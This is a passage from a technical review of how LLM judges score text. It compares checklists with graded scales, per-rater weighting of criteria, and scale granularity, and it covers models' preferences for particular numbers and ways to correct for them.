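Three judges that did poorly with graded scores, Mistral Small, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, account for more than 60% of the average gain on SummEval. Half of the judges gained less than 0.05, and GPT-4 Turbo gained only 0.012. The checklists raised all twelve judges' correlations on coherence but lowered nine of them on relevance, possibly because a relevant summary has to pick the most important facts, and yes/no questions capture such matters of degree poorly. On groundedness, which people had rated as 0 or 1, the checklists did worse for six of the twelve judges.

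Some of the gain may come from having more levels. A checklist of 25 questions allows 26 totals, so it should produce fewer ties than a 1-5 score. Stureborg and colleagues had already found that finer single scores raised GPT-4's correlation with expert ratings on the same dataset. Lee and colleagues checked whether averaging three graded scores would close the gap with the checklist, but only for Mistral Large on Topical-Chat, where the gap was already small. Averaging left the correlation at 0.639, compared with 0.645 for the checklist.

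With only the questions that people had written, about four per quality, the average correlation on SummEval was 0.46. Adding GPT-4o's questions brought the total from 15 to 113 but raised the correlation only to 0.48. The formula predicts such a small gain when the added questions overlap heavily with the originals.

Lee and colleagues also tried learning a weight for each question from a fifth of the SummEval data. The learned weights helped two judges and hurt the other ten. They may have been too noisy because there were so many questions and only about 320 summaries to learn from. The result also suggests that the exact weights matter little when all the questions concern one quality. They should matter more when a formula combines different qualities, such as accuracy and tone.

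### Agreement between judges and between people

The checklists had a much larger effect on agreement among the judges themselves. Krippendorff's alpha for the twelve judges rose from 0.09 to 0.48 on SummEval and from 0.06 to 0.45 on Topical-Chat. To see whether the yes/no format alone explained the rise, Lee and colleagues converted the graded scores into two categories, once with the middle score in the upper category and once with it in the lower. On SummEval, alpha was still only 0.11. However, they seem to have calculated the checklist figure from answers to individual questions. Judges agree more easily about whether a summary contains a spelling mistake than about whether it is fluent, so part of the improvement comes from asking easier questions.

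Judges can agree on every checklist question and still disagree with people if the checklist leaves out something people care about. To examine this, researchers had three people fill in the same checklists for 20 summaries. Their totals correlated slightly better with those of three large judges (Spearman 0.72 to 0.73) than with SummEval's original human grades (0.69). The sample is small, and the researchers chose it to cover a wide range of quality, which tends to raise correlations.

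According to Chen and colleagues, Mallinar and co-authors found in 2025 that yes/no criteria improved agreement between raters of health answers. This supports the claim that yes/no criteria are easier to apply consistently, but a consistent rubric can still give the wrong weight to a dangerous omission.

### Learning how each person weights the criteria

*LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of the weighting explanation. People held 223 conversations with assistants that answered questions about Microsoft's cloud service. After each conversation, they rated their overall satisfaction from 1 to 4 and answered eight narrower questions, such as how natural and concise the assistant was and how good its citations were. An LLM judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, answered the same nine questions about each conversation, using a separate prompt for each question.

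Hashemi and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict a person's satisfaction from the judge's nine score distributions. They trained it on 741 human ratings of other, simulated conversations. Some of its weights were shared by all raters and others were specific to each rater, so it could learn that one person cares more about citations and another about brevity.

| Basis for predicting satisfaction | Average error (root mean square) | Pearson correlation |
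|---|---|---|
| Judge's overall score, most probable value | 1.186 | 0.106 |
| Judge's overall score, probability-weighted average | 0.901 | 0.143 |
| Judge's overall score, adjusted to each person | 0.784 | 0.211 |
| All nine questions, one formula for everyone | 0.601 | 0.198 |
| All nine questions, adjusted to each person | 0.422 | 0.350 |

When everyone shared one formula, asking more questions raised the correlation only modestly, from 0.143 to 0.198. Adjusting the overall score to each person did about as well. The large gain came from doing both. This fits the weighting explanation, which predicts that separate scores help most when the formula reflects how a particular person combines them.

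The errors in this table suggest a bigger improvement than the correlations do, and the two are hard to reconcile. On the simulated conversations, always guessing the average rating gave an error of 0.82. If predictions have a correlation of 0.40 with the ratings, as these did there, their error can't be lower than

$$0.82 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.40^2} \approx 0.75$$

Hashemi and colleagues nevertheless report an error of 0.396 and conclude that the method explains about three quarters of the variance in the ratings. With a correlation of 0.40, it could explain at most 16%. The correlations are the more cautious evidence, but they still show a clear improvement over the overall score.

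People's overall scores differ both because they weight the criteria differently and because some people are more lenient than others. Hashemi and colleagues separated these two causes by giving the network each person's own answers to the eight narrower questions. With one formula for everyone, the correlation with that person's satisfaction in the real conversations was 0.582. Correcting for how each person used the 1-4 scale raised it to 0.650, and also letting the weights vary by person raised it to 0.717. Differences in weighting therefore accounted for about half of the improvement in the real conversations and about two thirds in the simulated ones.

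The judge's errors on the narrower questions were also a serious problem. Its answers about redundancy, conciseness and efficiency correlated with people's answers at only 0.03 to 0.06. A stronger judge might make fewer errors, and the weights would then matter more relative to those errors. The method also needs several hundred human ratings on every question, and the weights it learns for one group of people may not suit another.

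Some questions contributed far more than others. Leaving out the question about redundancy hardly changed the correlation (0.348). Leaving out the question about whether the assistant cited any sources lowered it to 0.075, below the correlation for the overall score alone. Because the result depends so heavily on one question, it may not carry over to conversations where citations matter less.

### Scores that influence each other

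Asking for several scores in one prompt takes less compute, but the judge's earlier scores are in its context when it generates the later ones. Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 score SummEval's summaries on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order, in a single output. The correlation between its coherence and consistency scores was 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human ratings. A coherent summary can contain factual errors, so these two scores should often differ.

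The coherence and consistency scores have a correlation of 0.979, so the coherence score predicts about 96% of the variance in the consistency score ($0.979^2$). Averaging the two adds almost no new information and effectively counts coherence twice.

Part of that correlation may exist because GPT-4 confuses the two qualities even when it scores them separately. Stureborg and colleagues isolated the effect of order better in a second experiment, where they moved coherence to different positions in GPT-3.5 Turbo's output and measured how well the coherence scores agreed with those of experts. Kendall's tau was 0.400 when coherence came first, and 0.391, 0.359 and 0.368 when it came second, third and fourth. This effect is much smaller than one might expect from the correlation of 0.979, but it supports scoring each quality in its own prompt, as Hashemi and colleagues did.

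Yes/no questions may suffer less from this problem, because a "yes" to one specific question probably influences the judge's other answers less than a high score for a broad quality does. Lee and colleagues put several questions in each prompt after a pilot test found no noticeable difference from asking them one at a time. They compared only overall performance, though, so related answers could still have influenced each other.

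### Criteria that lower agreement

A poor set of criteria can do worse than no criteria at all. Shen and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between two answers, first without a rubric and then with yes/no criteria that it had written for each request. With a rubric, the answer with the higher weighted total won. They used two collections of answer pairs: JudgeBench, which covers difficult knowledge, reasoning, math and coding questions, and Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which contains 10,200 human choices between chatbot answers. The figures are GPT-4o's accuracy in percent:

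| Method | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Rubric written from the request alone | 42.9 | 55.2 |
| Rubric written after seeing sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| Refined rubric, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| Refined rubric, weights adjusted for correlation | 73.3 | 73.7 |

Criteria written from the request alone lowered agreement with people by nearly 12 points. They may have been so general that both answers met them and the totals tied. Writing the criteria after seeing sample answers helped much more on JudgeBench, where a sample can reveal the right solution, but on human preferences the rubric still did slightly worse than no rubric. Llama 3.1 405B showed the same pattern on PPE, scoring 66.9% without a rubric, 56.7% with criteria written from the request alone, and 65.9% with criteria written after seeing sample answers.

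The refined rubrics follow from the theory about edge and correlation. If more than two of eight sample answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. It then removes duplicates and any criterion that favors an answer from Llama 3 8B, a weak model, over one from GPT-4o. This last filter can remove good criteria, because the stronger model's answer isn't always better. The average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20. Most of the improvement came from better criteria, since adjusting the weights for correlation added only 2.5 points on PPE.

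Criteria written by people aren't always useful. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists don't always improve a judge's evaluations, and that the harmful items often overlapped with ones people had written. The study used one English dataset for pairwise comparisons and one for single scores.

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha et al., 2026) tested how well LLM judges score an AI agent's plan for which software tools to call and in what order. The judges scored four qualities, including the choice of tools and their sequence, as 0, 0.5 or 1. The reference scores came from a program that compared each plan with a correct one. When Qwen3 32B judged plans by Llama 3.3 70B, a detailed prompt with a rubric for each quality raised agreement with the program by 4.8 to 6.5 points over a short free-form prompt. With a different judge and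 plans from a different model, the detailed prompt raised agreement by 3.9 points on easy requests but lowered it by 0.8 on hard ones.

Judges can also interpret a named criterion differently from the reference. In one case, two tool calls had to finish before a third, but the order of the first two didn't matter. The agent's plan listed those two in the opposite order from the reference plan. QwQ 32B gave the sequence a 1, while the program gave it 0.33 because only the third call was in the expected position. Both scores are defensible, but scoring sequence separately makes the disagreement visible, whereas it would have looked like noise in an overall score.

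### Turning three levels into two

Verma and colleagues also examined the effect of removing the 0.5 verdict. They changed each existing 0.5 to a 0 if the program's score was below 0.5, and to a 1 otherwise, rather than asking the judges for new yes/no verdicts.

| Judge | Share of 0.5 verdicts | Agreement, three levels | Agreement, two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 15.2% | 87.6% | 94.7% |
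| GPT-OSS 120B | 14.0% | 87.5% | 95.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.6% | 85.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.2% | 84.8% | 96.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 26.5% | 84.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.2% | 81.7% | 90.0% |

GPT-OSS 20B moved from fifth place to first, and the rank correlation between the two orders was only 0.03. The conversion caused this reshuffling because it replaced each 0.5 with the correct answer, which was the 0 or 1 the program had given that plan. Every uncertain verdict therefore counted as correct, and the two judges that used 0.5 most often gained the most.

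Verma and colleagues conclude that the three-level scale is better. But their conversion requires the answer, which no real judge would have. A fairer test would ask the judges for 0 or 1 from the start, or convert every 0.5 to the same number, as Lee and colleagues did with the middle of their graded scale.

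## When extra levels add information and when they add noise

Merging the levels of existing scores, as Verma and colleagues did, records the same judgments more coarsely. This can only discard information, unless whoever merges the levels already knows the right answers. So if a judge's view of an answer doesn't depend on the scale, its scores on a finer scale should correlate with human scores at least as well as its scores on a coarse one. A simple model shows how large that advantage should be and how much noise a finer scale would have to add to cancel it.

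### Rounding a fixed judgment

Suppose a person's score and a judge's score both depend on the answer's quality, and each also contains an error unrelated to the other's. If quality accounts for 60% of the variance in each score, the correlation $r$ between them is 0.60. The judge then rounds its score to one of $K$ levels.

Engineers faced the same problem when they converted analog signals to digital ones. Max (1960), in *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, worked out where to place $K$ levels so that the average squared rounding error is as small as possible for a signal that follows a bell curve. Call this error $D$, for scores with a variance of 1. Each level then sits at the mean of the scores it replaces. Rounding therefore multiplies the covariance with the person's scores by $1-D$, and the standard deviation of the judge's scores by $\sqrt{1-D}$. Dividing one by the other gives the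 new correlation:

$$r_K = r\,\frac{1-D}{\sqrt{1-D}} = r\sqrt{1-D}$$

| Levels | Rounding error $D$ | Correlation with the person, if $r$ = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.363 | 0.479 |
| 3 | 0.190 | 0.540 |
| 5 | 0.080 | 0.576 |
| 7 | 0.044 | 0.587 |
| 10 | 0.023 | 0.593 |
| 20 | 0.006 | 0.598 |

Evenly spaced levels do almost as well, with correlations of 0.575 for five levels and 0.592 for ten. In this model a finer scale never does worse, but nearly all of the gain comes from the first few levels. Adding more levels beyond five raises the correlation by at most 0.024.

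Research on human raters has produced similar findings. *The effect of number of rating scale categories* simulated clinical scales with 2 to 100 points and found that agreement between raters rose steadily up to seven points, then hardly changed. *Scale coarseness as a methodological artifact* treats the loss from coarse scales as a known bias in correlations and describes how to correct it.

The table assumes that a judge spreads its scores well. If a judge gives one score to 80% of answers and another to the remaining 20%, the correlation falls to 0.42, below the 0.48 for two evenly used levels, and 68% of pairs tie. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports a 67% tie rate for a GPT-5 judge that used only about 20 different scores on a 0-100 scale. Each pair consisted of answers to the same prompt, so many pairs may have been similar in quality. But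 the judge almost always picked a winner when it compared two answers directly, and the paper attributes many of the ties to coarse output rather than an inability to tell the answers apart.

### How much noise cancels the gain

A finer scale can still lower the correlation if it introduces errors that the coarser scale didn't have. Suppose it adds random noise with variance $v$, as a fraction of the variance of the judge's unrounded scores. This divides the correlation by $\sqrt{1+v}$, so ten levels beat five only if

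$$\frac{1-0.0229}{1+v} > 1-0.0799, \quad\text{that is,}\quad v < 0.062$$

Ten levels therefore stop helping once the added noise exceeds about 6% of the score variance. At that threshold, the noise has a standard deviation about a quarter as large as that of the scores. For a judge whose scores on a 1-10 scale have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, that is 0.4 points. The threshold is 45% for a move from two levels to five, but only about 2% for a move from ten levels to anything finer.

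Only noise that the finer scale adds counts toward this limit. In Yagubyan's experiment, the judges' repeated scores for the same answer varied by about 0.6 points, but they might vary just as much on a shorter scale, relative to its range.

Advocates of coarse scales worry that a judge that can't tell a 71 from a 74 will choose between them arbitrarily. The model gives a rough estimate of the harm. Suppose a judge can only sort answers into five evenly spaced bands but has to score them on a much finer scale, so it picks a number at random within the band. If $r$ is 0.60, its scores correlate with the person's at 0.557, compared with 0.575 if it just reported the band. The arbitrary choices do lower the correlation, but only by about 3%, and by about 1% if the judge can distinguish ten bands.

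Some published drops are much larger. In the experiment by Stureborg and colleagues, GPT-4's rank correlation with experts (Kendall's tau-b) fell from 0.428 on a 1-10 scale to 0.383 on a 1-100 scale. If the drop is real, and not a side effect of how tau-b treats ties, it corresponds to added noise equal to about a quarter of the score variance. Arbitrary choices between neighboring numbers would add far less, unless GPT-4 could distinguish only two or three levels of quality. It seems more likely that the longer scale changed how GPT-4 assigned scores.

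### Why exact agreement falls

Exact agreement is usually higher on coarse scales, because more levels give two raters more ways to disagree. In the table below, the person and the judge round their scores to the same set of levels, placed as in Max's calculation. Their unrounded scores correlate at 0.60 in every row.

| Levels | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 55% | 0.30 |
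| 5 | 37% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 21% | 0.09 |

Exact agreement falls by more than two thirds as levels are added, even though nobody's judgment gets worse, while the correlation in the earlier table rises from 0.48 to 0.59. Cohen's kappa also falls, because it counts a near miss as a complete miss. Kappa with squared weights has the same value as Cohen's kappa at two levels, 0.41, but rises toward 0.60 because it penalizes a one-level miss only slightly on a long scale.

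Real scores behave similarly. *PersistBench* (2026) tests whether chatbots use stored memories about a user when they shouldn't. To check the LLM judge, an annotator scored 102 answers on the judge's 1-5 scale. The researchers then reduced both the annotator's and the judge's scores to two categories, acceptable (1 or 2) and failure (3 to 5).

| Test | Exact agreement, 5 levels | Exact agreement, 2 levels | Weighted kappa, 5 levels | Kappa, 2 levels |
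|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant memories (52 answers) | 54% | 79% | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Sycophancy (50 answers) | 54% | 78% | 0.73 | 0.54 |

The judge didn't rescore anything, so the rise of about 25 points comes entirely from merging levels. A team comparing a five-level prompt with a pass/fail prompt could easily see a similar rise and conclude that pass/fail had made the judge more reliable. The kappas suggest that merging discarded some real agreement about how bad the failures were, although the samples are small.

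Changing the scale can raise or lower absolute agreement, as measured by the ICC, because it may also make the judge more or less lenient. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 mini score answers to the 500 prompts in Arena-Hard. After conversion to a range of 0 to 100, its average was 97.4 on the 0-5 scale and 93.3 on both the 0-10 and 0-100 scales. Rounding may explain some of this, since a judge that uses whole numbers on the 0-5 scale has to give an answer worth 93 either 80 or 100. In a separate test with eight models' answers and six scoring ranges, average scores moved by up to 10 points, but the models stayed in the same order, so rank correlations between models didn't change. Such a shift raises the ICC with a fixed set of human scores if it brings the judge's scores closer to them, and lowers it otherwise.

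### Three formats, one pool of answers

Gondara and colleagues provide a real test in which several measures give different verdicts. Three judges scored 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts three times: as accept or reject, from 1 to 5, and from 0 to 100. The reference was GPT-4's scores, not human ones. The results for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Nemotron 3 Nano were:

| Judge and measure | Accept/reject | 1-5 | 0-100 |
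|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Spearman, all answers | 0.636 | 0.685 | 0.722 |
| DeepSeek, tau-a within prompts | 0.222 | 0.344 | 0.384 |
| DeepSeek, tau-b within prompts | 0.548 | 0.527 | 0.515 |
| Nemotron, Spearman, all answers | 0.517 | 0.427 | 0.532 |
| Nemotron, tau-a within prompts | 0.156 | 0.224 | 0.297 |
| Nemotron, tau-b within prompts | 0.462 | 0.357 | 0.401 |

For DeepSeek, finer scales look better on two measures and worse on tau-b, which penalizes ties only lightly. The accept/reject format left at least two answers tied for first place on 78% of prompts, compared with 45% on the 0-100 scale. With ties broken at random, DeepSeek's top-scored answer was GPT-4's top choice on 50.5% of prompts with accept/reject, 58.2% with 1-5 and 60.7% with 0-100. The third judge, Qwen3.5 9B, showed nearly the same pattern.

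Going from 5 levels to 101 helped much less than going from 2 to 5, as the rounding model predicts. On the 0-100 scale, the three judges' scores tied as often as they would on a scale with only 7 to 10 equally common levels, so the lower rows of the rounding table apply.

Nemotron's Spearman correlation is the exception, falling by 17% when the judge moved from accept/reject to the 1-5 scale. Rounding scores to $K$ evenly used levels reduces a rank correlation to a fraction $\sqrt{1-1/K^2}$ of its original value, so the reduced rounding from moving from two levels to five would alone raise the correlation by about 13%. Random errors would have had to nearly double the variance of Nemotron's scores to turn that increase into the observed drop.

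But Nemotron's correlation was highest on the 0-100 scale, which should have done at least as badly if the extra levels had caused those errors. Nemotron also ordered answers to the same prompt better on the 1-5 scale, with tau-a rising by 44%, almost as much as DeepSeek's 55%. It may have applied the five levels more strictly to some prompts than to others, which would lower the correlation over all answers but not affect the order within a prompt. The share of prompts on which it picked GPT-4's favorite hardly changed, though, at 48.1% and 48.3%, so the extra levels may also have added some noise.

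The prompts also differed in wording. The accept/reject prompt asked whether the answer was of acceptable quality, the 1-5 prompt gave each level a label from "very poor" to "excellent", and the 0-100 prompt described only the endpoints. Any of these differences could have changed the standard Nemotron applied.

The better ordering from finer scales didn't lead to clearly better models. Gondara and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3 4B on answers that DeepSeek had selected using each scoring format. Models trained on accept/reject selections won less often than those trained on 1-5 selections in all 12 combinations of evaluation judge and amount of data kept. But most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance, since the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of 3 to 5 percentage points or more in win rate.

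### Are the newly separated pairs right?

Extra levels improve a judge's ordering only if the judge orders more than half of the newly separated pairs correctly. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) published figures that show whether this happens. They asked twelve judges to score pairs of answers to 5,000 prompts on a 1-5 scale and again on a 1-10 scale. The reference for each pair was GPT-4's preference, so the results show agreement with another model, not with people.

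They report strict agreement, which counts only the pairs where the preferred answer scored higher, and lenient agreement, which also counts ties as correct. The difference between the two is the share of ties, and whatever lenient agreement leaves out is the share of wrong orders. The results for four of the judges, in percent of pairs, were:

| Judge | Right, 5 → 10 points | Tied, 5 → 10 points | Wrong, 5 → 10 points |
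|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 50.1 → 61.2 | 42.5 → 27.1 | 7.4 → 11.7 |
| Phi-4 14B | 29.4 → 42.7 | 62.2 → 39.7 | 8.4 → 17.6 |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 35.7 → 38.9 | 51.8 → 44.2 | 12.5 → 16.9 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 16.9 → 34.3 | 69.0 → 33.8 | 14.1 → 31.9 |

On the ten-point scale, Llama's share of right pairs rose by 11.1 percentage points and its share of wrong pairs by 4.3, so about 72% of its net change was in the right direction. That is lower than the 87% for pairs it already separated on the five-point scale, presumably because the tied pairs were closer in quality. Phi-4's share of right pairs rose by 13.3 points and its share of wrong pairs by 9.2, or about 59% in the right direction.

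InternLM's extra levels did no better than chance. Moving from the five-point to the ten-point scale raised the share of pairs it got right by 17.4 percentage points and the share it got wrong by 17.8. Breaking its five-point ties with a coin flip would have given the same accuracy, about 51%. InternLM was already close to guessing on the five-point scale, with 16.9% of pairs right and 14.1% wrong, so the ten-point scale didn't cause this weakness.

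Qwen2.5 70B got slightly more of the additional pairs wrong than right. The net loss is only 1.2 points, so it may be chance, but the result shows that a large model doesn't necessarily benefit from more levels.

Averaged over all twelve judges, strict agreement rose from 33.8% to 43.2% and lenient agreement fell from 87.0% to 78.8%, so finer scales could look better or worse depending on the measure. With half credit for ties, average accuracy barely changed, from 60.4% to 61.0%.

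The ten-point prompt had more detailed instructions as well as more levels, because Girrbach and colleagues wrote a description for every level. The published version of that prompt describes levels up to 10 but still includes an instruction to give an integer between 1 and 5. Many of the scores were above 8, so either that instruction is a misprint or the judges followed the descriptions instead. If the judges did see the conflicting instruction, it could have added noise. The scores also came from sampling at temperature 0.7, and random differences between draws break more ties on a longer scale.

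Girrbach and colleagues also correlated the judges' scores with seven sets of reference ratings, from people or GPT-4, on five benchmarks. For the five judges with complete results on both scales, the average correlation was 0.582 on the five-point scale and 0.596 on the ten-point scale. The rounding model predicts 0.600 for ten points, so the finer scale seems to have added very little noise on average for these judges. The change varied by judge, and the correlation rose by 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B but fell by 0.02 for Qwen3 14B.

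### Separating the explanations

None of these experiments varies the number of levels alone. Li and colleagues allowed fractions, so they varied the range more than the number of levels, and the prompts of Gondara and colleagues and Girrbach and colleagues described the levels differently. The experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closer, because their prompt stayed the same except for the two endpoints. On IFEval, a test of whether models follow precise instructions, they counted how many answers' scores moved by more than 10 points out of 100 compared with the 0-5 scale:

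| Scale | Scores that moved by more than 10 points |
|---|---|
| 0-10 | 20.0% |
| 0-50 | 21.4% |
| 0-100 | 24.2% |
| 0-1000 | 20.7% |

The share is about the same for 0-1000 as for 0-10, though it should keep rising if each extension of the scale added noise. Rounding to whole numbers on the 0-5 scale moves a score by at most 10 points, so it can't explain the larger moves on the longest scales. Some of these moves may be ordinary variation between runs, which a second run on the 0-5 scale would reveal. The experiment had no human scores, so it can't show whether the moves brought the judge's scores closer to people's. The prompt also didn't describe the levels or require whole numbers.

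A full test would use one set of answers, one judge and one fixed set of human scores. To keep the range the same, every prompt could use a scale from 0 to 100 and list the scores the judge may give: 0, 50 and 100 for three levels, steps of 25 for five, steps of 10 for eleven, and every whole number for 101. All the prompts would describe 0, 50 and 100 in the same words. The judge would score each answer several times under each prompt so that researchers could measure random variation separately.

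The most informative test would compare the scores a judge gives on a five-level scale with its 101-level scores rounded to the same five levels. If both agree equally well with people, the longer scale only recorded the same judgment in finer steps. If the original five-level scores agree better, having 101 options made the judgment worse, and the repeated runs would show whether random noise was the reason. If the rounded scores agree better, the longer scale improved the judgment.

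Such a test needs many answers because the expected differences are small. The rounding model predicts 0.576 for five levels and 0.593 for ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, researchers would need about 1,000 answers if rounding were the only difference between the two sets of scores, and several thousand if the scores also varied substantially between runs. Li and colleagues had human scores for 150 answers.

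## Models' preferences for particular numbers

Arbitrary choices between neighboring scores have too small an effect to explain the larger drops on fine scales. Another possible cause is that a model tends to write some numbers more often than others, whatever it is grading. Its scores would then partly reflect that tendency. A longer scale offers different numbers, so the same judge could score the same answers differently.

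To see how a habit like this combines with a judgment, suppose that the value a model computes for each score $s$ has two parts:

$$z_s = g_s + b_s$$

Here $g_s$ is the evidence from the answer and $b_s$ is a constant preference for the number $s$. The softmax takes exponentials, so adding $b_s$ multiplies the probability of $s$ by $e^{b_s}$ before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. If $b_8$ is 0.69 and the other preferences are zero, the probability of 8 doubles before rescaling.

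| Answer | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth a 7, evidence only | 20% | **45%** | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Worth a 7, with the preference | 16% | 36% | **40%** | 8% | 0% |
| Worth a 9, evidence only | 0% | 10% | 25% | **45%** | 20% |
| Worth a 9, with the preference | 0% | 8% | **40%** | 36% | 16% |

A judge that outputs its most probable score now gives both answers an 8, though their weighted averages still differ, at 7.4 and 8.6. The preference for 8 also matters less when the evidence strongly favors another score. If, based on the evidence, 7 had a probability of 80% and 8 only 15%, 7 would still be the most probable score after doubling the weight of 8.

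### Round numbers and the top of the scale

Stureborg and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overused 90 and 95 across 64,000 scores given to summaries on a 1-100 scale. The scores also peaked at round numbers such as 60, 70 and 80. Most were above 70, but that may only mean the summaries were good. The gaps between the peaks are better evidence of a preference for particular numbers, since a pool of summaries is unlikely to contain thousands worth 90 and hardly any worth 92.

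In *CBEVAL*, Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024) had a model grade 1,000 student essays on a scale from 1 to 100. The model favored multiples of 5, and its most common grade was 65. The paper didn't compare these grades with human ones.

Rounding to multiples of 5 does little harm by itself, because it still leaves seven levels between 70 and 100, and the rounding model predicts little gain from more levels. The harm is much greater when most answers get the same one or two scores.

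Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, traced this stronger clustering to alignment, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people like. They compared how four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored translations in seven language pairs, on a scale from 0 to 9, before and after this training. The scores were spread out before alignment and concentrated around 8 afterwards. The distribution of human scores varied by language pair, but the aligned models' distributions often looked much alike.

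Sato and colleagues measured clustering by kurtosis, which is about 0 for a bell curve and very high when nearly all scores are the same. On English-German translations, alignment raised kurtosis from 0.27 to 128 for Gemma and from 0.41 to 53 for Mistral. It still improved the correlation with human scores in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and language pair, presumably because the aligned models followed the instructions better. The four exceptions were all for Gemma, on the language pairs where its scores were most tightly clustered.

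Across models and language pairs, higher kurtosis was associated with lower agreement (correlation of -0.60). The translations themselves may explain part of this. Human scores for the English-German translations were also sharply peaked, and when most translations are about equally good, any judge will give them similar scores and have difficulty ranking them.

The origin of these preferences is uncertain. *Benford's Curse* (2025) proposes that models learn digit preferences from web text, where numbers start with low digits more often than high ones. But that paper concerns numerical reasoning, and a preference for starting numbers with 1 or 2 wouldn't produce scores of 8 or 95.

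### Correcting for a preference

Experiments that change or remove a preference are stronger evidence than a histogram. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measured preferences without giving the model anything to grade. They put the instructions for a grading task in the prompt, then asked for a random whole number on the task's scale. A model with no preference would give all $K$ numbers the same probability. Asato and colleagues averaged the actual probabilities over ten wordings of the request and used them to correct the judge's real scores:

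$$z'_s = z_s + \lambda \log\frac{1/K}{p_{\text{random}}(s)}$$

The strength of the correction, $\lambda$, ranged from 0.1 to 1 and was tuned on separate items with human scores. In the example above, a $\lambda$ of 1 would exactly cancel the doubled weight of 8.

The tests covered five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and used weighted averages as scores. The table shows average Spearman correlations with human scores. The last column gives results for contextual calibration, an older correction that estimates a model's preferences for particular numbers by replacing the text to be scored with a placeholder such as "N/A".

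| Task and scale | Uncorrected | Random-number correction | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of chatbot answers, 0-4 | 0.130 | 0.138 | 0.156 |
| Coherence of summaries, 1-5 | 0.344 | 0.380 | 0.368 |
| Similarity of two sentences, 0-5 | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.681 |
| Relatedness of two sentences, 0-5 | 0.563 | 0.617 | 0.628 |

Agreement with people improved clearly on three of the four tasks, so number preferences had probably been lowering it. But most of the gains came from a few models. On sentence similarity, Llama 3.1 8B's correlation rose from 0.075 to 0.470, accounting for more than 80% of the total improvement. Qwen2.5 14B and Mistral 7B were already at about 0.8 and gained less than 0.01. On relatedness, only Llama and Gemma 2 9B improved noticeably.

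On helpfulness, four of the five judges gave most answers a 3, although 4 was the most common human score. The models rarely chose 3 when they picked random numbers, so correcting for this made 3 even more likely. Their overuse of 3 therefore seems to come from how they graded the answers, not from a general tendency to output that number.

The preferences also depended on the prompt. When asked only for a random number, Llama favored the top of the scale and Qwen favored 1, but adding the task instructions changed these patterns considerably. A developer would have to measure the preference again for every task and use some human scores to set the strength of the correction. When Asato and colleagues allowed $\lambda$ values up to 10, the average correlation on summaries fell to 0.314, below the uncorrected result.

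Spreading out a judge's scores can raise or lower their correlation with human scores, because it adds no information about which texts deserve higher ones. Sato and colleagues reweighted each judge's sampled scores to bring their distribution closer to that of human scores. For Mistral on English-German translations, this reduced kurtosis from 53 to 3.4 but also lowered the correlation with human scores from 0.198 to 0.147. Llama's correlation rose from 0.347 to 0.380 on the same translations but fell from 0.180 to 0.021 on corrections of grammatical errors.

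### Renumbering the same five levels

Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, kept five levels and changed only their numbers. The judges scored the coherence of SummEval's summaries, with these Spearman correlations with human ratings:

| Judge | 0-4 | 1-5 | 2-6 | 3-7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.384 | 0.309 | 0.257 | **0.426** |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.245 | **0.370** | 0.355 | 0.349 |
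| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.452 | **0.468** | 0.313 | 0.336 |

The gap between each judge's best and worst range was 0.13 to 0.17. The rounding model predicts a gain of only 0.017 when moving from five levels to ten, so a difference between a 1-5 and a 1-10 scale could easily come from the particular numbers used rather than the number of levels. Some of the drop on 2-6 and 3-7 may instead occur because small models can lose track of an unusual range and answer on a familiar one.

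Smaller models tended to overuse the same numbers as larger models from the same family. On the 2-6 scale, for example, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters both gave mostly 4s. Fujinuma corrected the larger model by subtracting a fraction of the smaller model's log probabilities from the larger model's. This cancels preferences that both models share and leaves most of the larger model's judgment intact.

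Averaged over the four ranges, the correction raised the correlation from 0.344 to 0.375 for Llama 3.1 8B, using a 1-billion-parameter model as the smaller model, and from 0.392 to 0.438 for Qwen2.5 14B. The gains were largest on the 2-6 scale. On the two ranges where Llama already did best, the correction lowered its correlation by about 0.02.

### Turning the scale upside down

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the scale so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor. They then converted the reversed scores back by subtracting them from 6. A judge that relies only on the descriptions should end up with the same scores. To allow for ordinary variation between runs, Kim and colleagues also repeated the normal prompt. The table shows how often two scores for the same summary matched exactly on SummEval, for six of the seven judges:

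| Judge | Normal prompt twice | Normal and reversed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 16.9 |
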